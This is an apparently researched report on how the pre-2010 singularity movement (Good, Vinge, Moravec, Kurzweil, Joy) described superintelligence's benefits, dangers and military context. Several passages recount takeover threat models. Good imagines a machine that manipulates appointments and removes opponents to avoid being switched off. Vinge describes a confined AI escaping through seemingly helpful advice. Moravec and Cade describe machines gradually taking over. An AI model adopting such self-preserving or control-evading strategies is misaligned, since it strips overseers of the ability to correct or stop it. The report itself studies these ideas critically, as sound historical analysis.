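# How the technological singularity movement described AI's benefits, dangers and military use before 2010

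## What the singularity movement was

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in the future when greater-than-human intelligence starts to change the world so fast that earlier models of it stop working. From the 1960s until about 2009, a loose collection of mathematicians, engineers, novelists and activists argued that this point was probably only decades away and that people should prepare for it. This report calls them the "singularity movement" for convenience. They had no common programme, and by 2007 one of them was publicly complaining that they meant different things by "singularity".

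### Three meanings of "singularity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, made this complaint on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), then called the Singularity Institute, which he had helped to found. He sorted talk about the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

The first school is the intelligence explosion, which the British statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine (later writers say "superintelligence") as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design an even better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

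Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put Good's argument into numbered premises so that a sceptic could see which one to dispute. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that soon after that there will be AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Each premise is qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, a ban, or lack of interest. The argument depends most on the third premise, which rests on Good's reasoning about machines designing machines. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, also assumes for simplicity that one scale can measure intelligence across very different systems, and admits that people might dispute this.

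A second idea often travels with the first. Suppose that computer speed doubles every two years, and that human-level AIs take over the design work. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The intervals add up to a finite sum:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In theory, machine speed passes every finite level within four years. Chalmers calls this the speed explosion and credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985. Physical limits rule out infinite speed but allow a very large increase. The speed explosion is independent of the intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming cleverer. Yudkowsky published a version of the speed argument in 1996 and later marked it obsolete.

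Yudkowsky's second school, the "event horizon", is about the limits of prediction and comes from Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) describes the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue: anyone who could predict its exact moves would have to play chess at its level. In the strong form of the view, nobody can predict anything about a world run by superhuman minds. Vinge listed four routes to such minds, not all of them AI: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

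The third school is accelerating change, and its main proponent is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes his definition of the singularity as a period of technological change so rapid and so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". The definition does not mention a machine smarter than a person, although Kurzweil expected one. He argues that information technology grows exponentially at a predictable rate, so the twenty-first century will bring about twenty thousand years of progress instead of a hundred. In its strong form, this school holds that forecasters can use the growth curve to predict when a technology will arrive.

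The three core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky noted, but the three strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of superhuman AI. He would be predicting what Vinge says nobody can predict. He would also be assuming that progress keeps its old pace after the designers have become much faster, which Good's argument denies.

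The three ideas are worth separating, although the texts don't always do so. Vinge uses all three within a few pages. He predicts the date of the singularity from the steady improvement of hardware, quotes Good to explain how it would happen, and then says that what follows is unknowable. The differences matter when assessing danger. If change follows a smooth curve, people can see trouble coming and plan for it. If Vinge is right about the limit to prediction, they can do little more than set the starting conditions well. If Good is right, much depends on what the first ultraintelligent machine is like.

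### From 1958 to 2009

The word "singularity" is older than the movement. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a long obituary of his close friend the mathematician, devotes one sentence to a conversation they had about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". He does not date the conversation or make clear which of them chose the word. Vinge, who made the passage famous, thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman intellect.

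Good's paper came next. In a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he traces it to talks in October 1962 and January 1963 and to a draft he finished in May 1964. The volume it appeared in has a 1965 copyright, but many scholars cite the paper as 1966. Chalmers says it was largely unappreciated at the time, but according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Stanley Kubrick consulted Good about computing and AI for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

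The idea got its name almost twenty years later. In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a piece of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni* that compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole and complained that it made realistic stories about the far future impossible to write. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children*, his book on the future of robot and human intelligence, in 1988. Vinge made his case more fully at a symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993, which NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Kurzweil published his two main books on the subject, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*, in 1999 and 2005.

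The movement's organisations came late. Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and it became the main advocate of the argument that a superintelligence needs the right goals from the start. The Singularity Summit, a public conference, began in 2006. In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which offered short courses on new technology but no degrees.

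Most of these people gave dates, which Chalmers collected. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come in 2021, and Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive by 2030. Kurzweil expected the singularity itself in about 2045, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* reported. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed, but Vinge's range has not yet ended.

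### Who belonged and who read them

Few people argued seriously about these questions. Much of the debate took place on the email list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits. A selection from one debate there, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), contains fifteen posts on Vinge's singularity by eight people, including Vinge, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the Australian writer Damien Broderick. More people may have taken part, since this is only a selection, but the same few names recur throughout the movement's history.

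Academics mostly avoided the subject. In 2010, Chalmers observed that the discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and in workshops run by the Singularity Institute. He suspected that its speculative flavour had put academics off. He listed a few exceptions, including Moravec, Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had organised some events. Another was the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who held symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Chalmers himself took up the subject in earnest only after he was invited to speak at the 2009 Summit in New York. He then gave talks on it at other places, including West Point, the US Army's academy.

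Science fiction fans knew the idea well by the end of the 1980s. By 1994 a science fiction magazine had published a joke describing it as an illness whose sufferers talk excitedly about the singularity and call genetic engineering obsolete. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* reached a general audience. It topped Amazon's list of science bestsellers in October 2005, and the *New York Times* reviewed it. Most people who heard the word in those years probably heard it in Kurzweil's sense.

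The religion scholars Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, put Moravec and Kurzweil at the centre of the movement and leave Vinge to a footnote. They call it "Apocalyptic AI" and say it follows the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypse, moving from dissatisfaction with mortal bodies to a glorious new world in which minds live on inside machines. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky had already mocked this sort of description, calling "geek religion" a lazy fourth meaning of the singularity. The comparison fits Moravec and Kurzweil, who promised that people could move their minds into computers, but it fits Good's argument about machine design much less well. A resemblance to older prophecies also doesn't show whether a forecast about computers is true.

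### The military setting

Several of these ideas took shape close to the American defence establishment. Ulam records that von Neumann, in his last years, chaired a committee on intercontinental missiles and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. In his note, Good thanks a typist at "IDA", almost certainly the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon.

The whole field of AI depended on the same funder, the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA. The two most important American centres, Marvin Minsky's laboratory at MIT and John McCarthy's at Stanford, got most of their money from it. In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme to build a self-driving army vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

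AI was slow to produce usable weapons. ABC-CLIO's *The Revolution Has Arrived*, a chapter on the history of military robotics, quotes a 1989 forecast by Paul Lehner that most defence AI projects then under way would fail to produce useful systems in the near term. The chapter counts the forecast as refuted two years later, when Patriot missile batteries were used in the 1991 Gulf War. That is generous to Patriot, whose record analysts soon disputed, and it stretches "AI" to cover the automatic control of a missile battery. The chapter also concedes that few autonomous systems were in service nearly three decades after Lehner wrote, so his forecast was at least partly right.

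In 1993 Vinge looked thirty years ahead and predicted the end of the human era. The US Army had recently commissioned a forecast covering a similar period. In March 1988 an assistant secretary of the Army asked for a study of the technologies that would matter to ground warfare over at least the next thirty years. Well over a hundred people worked on the resulting National Research Council report, *STAR 21* (1992). Its concepts include very small unmanned aircraft, remotely operated ground vehicles, a robot vehicle that helps the individual soldier, and a simple robot that can hold ground.

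Robots reached the battlefield in large numbers only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The standard figures come from P. W. Singer, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution and author of *Wired for War* (2009). *War of the Machines* (Singer, 2010) describes how engineers and officers had been trying since the early 1970s to persuade "a reluctant Pentagon brass" that battlefield robots were a good idea. In *War Machines*, the magazine text of the same article, a robotics executive recalls that the Pentagon would not return his calls before the attacks, but afterwards told him to make the machines as fast as he could.

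Writers often say the United States had 7,000 unmanned aircraft and 12,000 unmanned ground vehicles at the end of the decade. The aircraft figure is from slightly later, as it first appears in Singer's March 2010 testimony to Congress, *Unmanned Systems and Robotic Warfare*. Brookings' *Wired for War?* (2009) gives an exact count for the end of 2008.

| Date | Unmanned aircraft | Ground robots | Source |
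|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | a handful | 0 | Singer |
| End of 2004 | no figure | about 150 | Singer |
| End of 2005 | no figure | 2,400 | Singer |
| End of 2008 | 5,331 | over 12,000 | Brookings |
| March 2010 | over 7,000 | over 12,000 | Singer |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The ground figures up to 2005 seem to describe the force in Iraq, while the later ones cover the whole American inventory. The totals also combine very different machines. An unmanned aircraft could be a missile-armed Predator with a wingspan of about 48 feet or a tiny Raven used to watch the next city block. Most of the ground robots Singer describes were like the PackBot, a lawnmower-sized machine that soldiers used to find and defuse roadside bombs. Armed ground robots were new, and included SWORDS, which could fire a rifle and a rocket launcher, and MAARS, which its maker introduced in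 2007 with a machine gun and a grenade launcher.

Hardly any of these systems were autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Crews flew the Predator by remote control, often from the United States, although later versions could take off and land by themselves and track twelve targets at once. The closest to an autonomous weapon in Singer's account is C-RAM, an automatic gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. People programmed it beforehand, and once it was running, the operator had about half a second to overrule it.

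Singer told Congress that by 2010, 43 other countries were building, buying or using military robots. He was a policy analyst and not part of the singularity movement, but his work reached people who cared about the movement's questions. A member of an email list on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with the full range of human abilities) posted his entire 2010 article and urged the others to discuss the technology. The member wrote that battlefield robots were "the closest to real AGI there is".

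## Good, Vinge and Moravec: rivalry makes superhuman machines unavoidable

Long before armies owned thousands of robots, Good, Vinge and Moravec had each concluded that somebody would build superhuman machines, whether or not it was wise. Good at first believed that humanity needed such a machine, but late in life he seems to have expected it to wipe humanity out. Vinge saw no way to stop the development of these machines but would have liked more time. Moravec wanted to build them quickly and did not much mind if they took over.

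### Good's case for building it early

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The documentary maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, takes this as a response to the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, which Good thought people could not solve without better thinking than their own. Barrat also guesses that the paper was linked to Good's experience of computers helping to save Britain in the Second World War. Good worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and helped to build and program one of the first electronic computers. In 1996, Good said he wrote the paper after studying neural networks.

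Good had set out the first steps of the argument in 1962, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby but spent only about a million of them on the human form. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times as much as the lizard machine, and "the baby Newton and better" would cost a small percentage more than that. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

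By 1965 Good was making the argument in economic terms. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had objected that there was no sense in building a machine as clever as a man when it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. Both versions of the argument assume that human intelligence is not a natural ceiling, and Good had no proof of this. In 1962 he had considered the possibility that very large brains become "mentally unbalanced", much as firms and countries can grow too big, and he thought it only "odds on" that machines had no ceiling. If they did have one, he expected the great advances to come from specially bred men and women.

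Machines would then design better machines in a runaway process. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention anyone need make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that people who quote the passage almost always drop this proviso. Dropping it makes Good sound like a simple optimist. But the proviso is circular, because it relies on the machine to explain how to control the machine, and such advice is worth having only from a machine that already wants to help. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments on the forum LessWrong, lukeprog (2012) quotes Good making a similar suggestion in 1982. Good would not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems of making a machine ethical.

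### Why the off switch may fail

Good had seen the danger before he wrote any of this. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report for IBM, Good (1959) predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and that people would no longer need to work. The result could be utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings". The report already contains the idea of an intelligence explosion, and the word "explosion", although Barrat dates the idea to Good's talks of 1962.

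In 1962, Good considered whether a machine that felt neither pleasure nor pain could have aims. He replied that a homing missile behaves as if it has them, and that perhaps machines could feel after all. Although his example was a weapon, he used it only to make a point about minds.

Good returned to the danger in 1970. Some people had suggested that operators should be ready to cut the machine's power. In the passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good explains how the machine could prevent this. It could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and pick older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, then replace them with robots. It could ridicule its opponents as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprison or execute them later.

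In this story, the machine uses no force until the end. It gives advice, which people take because each piece seems reasonable. The argument therefore applies only to a machine that people already trust with appointments, so there is good reason not to trust a machine with any. Good instead wanted people to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

He also wanted an association to study the problem. He argued that even a small chance of an early ultraintelligent machine justified one, because the effects would be so large, and he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. The Singularity Institute, which took up much of this work, was founded in 2000.

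### From world government to "lemmings"

In the early 1960s Good was fairly relaxed about rivalry between states. He thought separate machines might come into conflict, so he wanted there eventually to be only one, under United Nations control. Even if America and Russia built the first two machines, he thought the machines could hold a summit conference by satellite, where they would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this a possible route to world government and guessed that it would all happen in 1978.

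The tone is playful ("Oracles of the world unite!"), but his reason was that machines can exchange information much faster than a human committee, so it would be economical for them to act as one. He doesn't explain why two machines serving hostile governments would merge, or why the governments would let them. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, mentions a similar hope, a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised cooperation between countries. The name seems to play on "push-button war", a common phrase at the time for a nuclear exchange.

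In a 1966 passage that lukeprog quotes at length, the British science writer C. M. Cade drew a much darker conclusion from the same rivalry. Cade argued that a machine with superhuman powers of thought would take a major national effort to build, so a state that built one would want full value from it and would use it to make major decisions of national policy. The state's leaders would then face an "awful dilemma": the machine would make poor decisions if they limited the information they gave it, but if they didn't, they would in effect surrender the country to its judgement.

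Cade did not think this would deter governments. He thought any major nation under "a superior, unemotional intelligence" would quickly dominate the world, so somebody would build such a machine, and if the West did not, a dictatorship would. The other major nations would then have to hand control to "mechanical ministers" or submit to nations that already had. He expected the process to end in a single dictatorship over the whole Earth.

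Good and Cade both predicted a world with one supreme authority, which Bostrom later called a "singleton". In Good's version, the machines agree with each other. Cade's argument is better because it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. Each government does what seems sensible given what the others may do, and all of them lose control. The weak point in Cade's argument is the claim that a machine-led state would win quickly, since sound decisions do not by themselves give a country more soldiers, factories or oil.

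By the end of his life Good seems to have come round to something like Cade's view. In 1998, when he was eighty-two, the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but his former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to Barrat, who prints part of it. Good recalls his opening sentence about survival and writes that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thinks that "we are lemmings" and that international competition makes it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over.

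The evidence for this reversal is one little-known document in Barrat's account. It quotes a line from the 1965 paper, about man constructing "the deus ex machina in his own image", and the quotation matches the original. Barrat overstates the change when he calls it a U-turn, because Good was already writing about extermination in 1959. The real change was in his view of rivalry. In 1962 he expected two hostile powers to end up sharing one peaceful machine, but in 1998 he blamed competition between countries for making the takeover impossible to prevent.

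### Vinge: why no ban would hold

Vinge had already made competition the centre of his case in 1993. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, and his reasoning has four steps:

1. Superhuman intelligence is technically possible, and steady progress in hardware is bringing it closer.
2. Every advance in automation gives whoever has it a competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic".
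3. A law or custom against an advance does not remove the advantage. It only ensures that someone else gets it first.
4. Fear makes no difference. Progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

This argument mentions the military in only one word, but it applies to armies as much as to anyone. Its second step is the strongest because Vinge is talking about every advance, including the design software and mathematical tools that engineers already used in 1993. A government that wanted to stop short of superhuman machines would have to give up many useful advances without knowing which was the last safe one.

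The fourth step is weaker. If every government were terrified, they would share an interest in stopping, but would need a way to check on one another. Vinge does not discuss inspections or treaties, and the bans he mentions come from science fiction. He offers no evidence that rivalry would keep governments from holding back.

Vinge did take seriously the possibility that the first step was false. At a workshop in August 1992, he reports, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, and that the largest computers might therefore fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge thought, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the design work. People would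 probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

The majority's estimate implies a date between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030. Vinge named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years.

### Why Vinge rejected confinement and rules

If nobody could ban the machine, perhaps its builders could lock it up. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house, with only a limited flow of data to and from masters who think a million times more slowly. The numbers are striking. There are about 8,766 hours in a year, so for the prisoner one hour of outside time lasts

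1,000,000 ÷ 8,766 ≈ 114 years

If the prisoner spent five years working out a plan, less than three minutes would pass for the guards. If a guard spent one minute typing a reply, the prisoner would wait almost two years for it. Vinge thought such a mind would probably burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would feel to it like about 57,500 years.

Vinge called a mind that is human but faster "weak superhumanity". He expected "strong superhumanity" to be different in kind, and doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran for a thousand years. A strongly superhuman machine would presumably be even harder to confine than a weakly superhuman one.

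The arithmetic measures only thinking time. The prisoner still learns about its guards at the guards' speed, and if they read one page an hour, it can use only one page an hour to influence them. But in Vinge's symposium text, the prisoner gets out by offering "helpful advice" that happens to set it free. The guards built the machine because they wanted its advice, so they can hardly ignore everything it tells them. This closely resembles Good's machine that recommends its own operators.

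The other way to restrain the machine was to build rules into its mind, like the laws for robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge found the idea attractive. He imagined a willing servant with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. But he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would lead people to develop the more dangerous kind.

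In Vinge's account, rivalry defeats safety rules in the same way it defeats bans. This argument depends on how much the rules reduce a machine's ability. If a safe machine were just as useful as an unsafe one, a rival would gain nothing by removing the rules. Vinge assumed that the reduction would be large, as Cade had when he said that a machine with limited information would make poor decisions. Yudkowsky later tried to avoid the problem with Friendly AI, which relies on the machine's goals rather than on restraints.

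### Intelligence amplification

Vinge still thought that people could influence how the singularity began, and he suggested paying more attention to a route he called intelligence amplification, the use of computers to make people more intelligent. He thought it was probably much easier than pure AI, because in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test.

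Many of his suggestions were modest. Chess tournaments could admit teams of people and computers, and local networks could help groups work better than any of their members. Others involved surgery, such as a direct link to the brain, which even at 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to choose from menus. He thought the internet was progressing fastest of all and might lead to the singularity before anything else did.

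Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building a mind from scratch. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the version he published in *Whole Earth Review*, he admits that he could not. He writes that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite" and that people have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly. He thinks a mind built from scratch might turn out to be kinder. This is awkward for Vinge, because if human rivalry makes the singularity impossible to prevent, amplification would give the rivals better minds without making them less competitive.

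### Moravec's case for haste

In a passage from *Mind Children* that lukeprog quotes, Moravec writes that the machines "threaten our existence" and that even those no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages in competition. His reason for rushing to build them anyway is that "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". He argues that sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the Earth or the sun will expand. A bigger, more varied and more capable culture can better detect and deal with such dangers, and one that grows fast enough "has a finite chance of surviving forever".

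That last claim sounds impossible, since a culture that takes even a small risk every century ought to run out of luck in the end. It works if the risk keeps shrinking. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a culture has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed in each century. Its chance of lasting fifty centuries is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent, and the figure goes on falling towards zero. But if growth halves the danger every century, the chance of lasting for ever is

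0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

The mathematics supports growth but gives little reason to hurry, so the case for haste has to rest mainly on competition. The sun will not expand for billions of years, and very large asteroid impacts are extremely rare, so taking another century to make the machines safer would add almost nothing to those risks. A new virus is a more urgent danger, but dealing with one does not obviously require a superhuman machine.

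Moravec also says "our culture" where another writer might say "humanity", and the difference matters because he would not count it as a failure if machines replaced people and carried on their culture. In *The Universal Robot*, a paper for the 1993 symposium where Vinge also spoke, he describes two kinds of human heredity, a biological one carried in DNA and a cultural one passed on through example, language, books and, recently, machines. The cultural part already contains far more information and changes much faster, and with fully intelligent robots it could continue without biology. Because the robots would learn human skills, share human goals and be shaped by human values, he thinks people could see them as their children.

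He expected this to happen in stages:

| Period | What the robots can do | Moravec's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | move about, handle objects and follow fixed programs | reptile |
| 2010–2020 | learn from reward and punishment | small mammal |
| 2020–2030 | simulate a task before doing it | monkey |
| 2030–2040 | reason about the world around them | human being |
| After 2050 | replace people in every essential task | none |

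In Moravec's account, the robots begin as "literal-minded slaves". As they become more competent, they make more decisions for themselves and so slowly develop their own purposes, while people come to depend on them. Eventually machines run the companies and do the research. Industry moves into space, which pays for the Earth to become a kind of nature reserve where "meek humans" live. Moravec used the term "genetic takeover" for the moment when machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. They do not need to seize power, because by then they are already doing all the work.

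Moravec wrote that the first robots would clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals, weed lawns, run races and investigate bomb threats. He said little there about armies, but soldiers soon wanted large numbers of robots to investigate bomb threats. The PackBots they used in Iraq were much simpler than the robot Moravec had in mind.

### What they disagreed about

Whether Moravec's future counts as a success depends partly on whether the machines are conscious. Good wrote in 1970 that if people died out, the society of machines might carry on in a complex and interesting way, but without consciousness it would be "only a zombie world" and there would be no point to it. He gave such a world a value of zero. He ranked it above many human societies, in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he gave those a value below zero. Moravec predicted that the machines would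 "not long remain soulless", which would answer Good's worry if true, but a robot that makes its own decisions might still feel nothing.

Vinge didn't want humans to hand over control to children of any kind. At best, he hoped that humans would become their own successors and that those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly. Even this troubled him, because a mind that kept growing for thousands of years might have little in common with the person it used to be. He thought the worst outcomes might be worse than extinction, since minds about as capable as a human's could become components in larger systems, some of them only processing signals. He also repeated Drexler's remark that governments with nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

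They also disagreed about how long people would have to adjust. Moravec's robots develop over half a century, so people could correct some of their mistakes along the way. Vinge thought the world might enter the "Post-Human era" within a month or two of the first superhuman machine, or even a day or two. People would then have to do most of the useful work before that machine existed, and Vinge admitted he was not sure what that work should be. He said that, despite his optimism about technology, he would sometimes have been more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

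For the time after superhuman machines arrive, Vinge returned to Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", the principle that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He thought it was wonderful, but most of his friends did not believe in it, and he found it hard to say what the superior would gain by following it.

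## Kurzweil and Joy: promise, peril and giving technologies up

Moravec thought machines would replace people, and Vinge was afraid they might. Ray Kurzweil agreed that machines would overtake the human mind, but he expected people to merge with them. He made the movement's fullest case that the singularity would be beneficial. He also provoked one of the movement's best-known critics, the software engineer Bill Joy, who read part of a Kurzweil book in 1998 and came to believe that people should give up some kinds of research.

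### Accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, so each generation takes less time than the last. When Spicer (2009), in *Ray Kurzweil Interview*, asked him to explain his vision of the future as he would to a twelve-year-old, he said that thirty steps of one reach 30, but thirty doublings reach about a billion. The computer he had shared as a student at MIT took up half a building. He said a phone in 2009 was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, so a dollar bought a billion times more computing, and he expected the same gain again within 25 years.

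He applied similar reasoning to progress as a whole, which he thought was doubling its pace every decade. His figure of twenty thousand years of progress in the twenty-first century follows from this. If each decade counts at the pace it reaches by its end, the century contains

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If each decade counts at its opening pace, the total is half as large.

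Kurzweil's claim that progress is accelerating is hard to test because progress has no unit. His evidence is a set of charts in which turning points in the history of life and technology get closer together toward the present. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) combined fifteen lists from other thinkers and reference works to show that he had not picked the events to suit himself, and the pattern remained. But people who write such lists know far more about the last century than about the last million years and find more recent events worth recording, so fifteen lists with this bias will produce the same curve. His figures for computing are much more reliable, because people can count calculations and look up prices.

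The date of 2045 is really a forecast about computing. Kurzweil estimates that it takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do what one human brain does, so ten billion brains come to 10²⁶. He expects the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000 each. In the early 2030s he has $1,000 buying 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and in the mid-2040s 10²⁶. The computing power that the world adds in a year is then:

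- early 2030s: 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second
- mid-2040s: 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second

The later figure is a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and Kurzweil calls that the singularity. Growing from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ requires the computing power available at a given price to double thirty times in about thirteen years, or roughly every five months. In 2005 he estimated that it was doubling about once a year. He reaches 2045 only by assuming that the doubling time will keep shrinking as a growing industry spends more on research.

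Human-level AI, which Kurzweil called "strong AI", also needed software. He thought engineers would develop this software by copying the brain's methods, since the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. He expected that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He told Spicer that he had been "very consistent" about 2029.

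### The gains he promised

Kurzweil expected three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), and by robotics he mainly meant AI. Genetics would come first, and in *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) predicted that society would feel its full effects by 2020. He cited an estimate by the nanomedicine researcher Robert Freitas that eliminating half of all medically preventable conditions would extend life expectancy by 150 years. Preventing 90 per cent of medical problems would let people live for more than a thousand years.

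Numbers of this size are possible only if ageing stops. Someone whose risk of dying stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year would live another thousand years on average. But an adult's risk doubles about every eight years, so halving it at every age would add only about eight years of life. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil therefore relies on the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who divided ageing into seven kinds of damage, including mutations and the loss of cells, and proposed a remedy for each. The most dramatic evidence came from a tiny worm, whose lifespan researchers had extended sixfold by changing the genes that control its insulin and sex hormones. This showed that genes can control the speed of ageing in a simple animal, but not that ageing can be reversed in people.

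Kurzweil predicted that nanotechnology would end hunger and poverty, because machines working at the scale of molecules would turn cheap raw materials into almost any product. He also expected better solar cells to supply clean energy and "nanobots", robots about the size of a blood cell, to clean up pollution. In 2006 he predicted that the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology would come around 2025, a few years before strong AI.

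Kurzweil expected the merger to begin around 2030. Billions of nanobots would enter the brain through its capillaries and connect its neurons to one another and to outside computers. They would also replace the signals from the senses to create virtual worlds in which people could change bodies at will. The biological part of the mind would stay the same size while the machine part at least doubled in power every year, so the machine part would soon do most of the thinking. He still called the result human, because it would grow out of human civilisation.

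People could refuse all this. In his 2001 essay for the website Edge, Kurzweil says that machines would seem to such people to be "their transcendent servants", and that looking after these people would take only a tiny part of the machines' mental capacity. In his 2005 book, an imaginary woman called Molly objects that she does not want to be a "revered pet". Kurzweil replies that keeping nature intact would take few resources, since living things make up less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. He compares this to saving the rainforest, but Molly points out how badly that is going, and he has no good answer. The arrangement would last only as long as the machines wanted it to, as with Moravec's nature reserve.

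### Joy's alarm

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, describes meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which included a passage about people becoming so dependent on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Readers learned only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his argument, which was close to what Moravec was predicting with approval.

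Joy's own argument started with self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a robot, an engineered organism or a nanobot could copy itself and quickly get out of control. To build a nuclear weapon, a state needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons usually took large-scale programmes. The GNR technologies would require neither rare materials nor large facilities. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and thought it would put extreme violence within reach of individuals and small groups.

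He also thought the danger now came from companies rather than governments, whose laboratories had developed most twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction. Companies were developing the GNR technologies because they expected to make a great deal of money, and there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers". Competition pushed them on even though they faced no enemy like Hitler.

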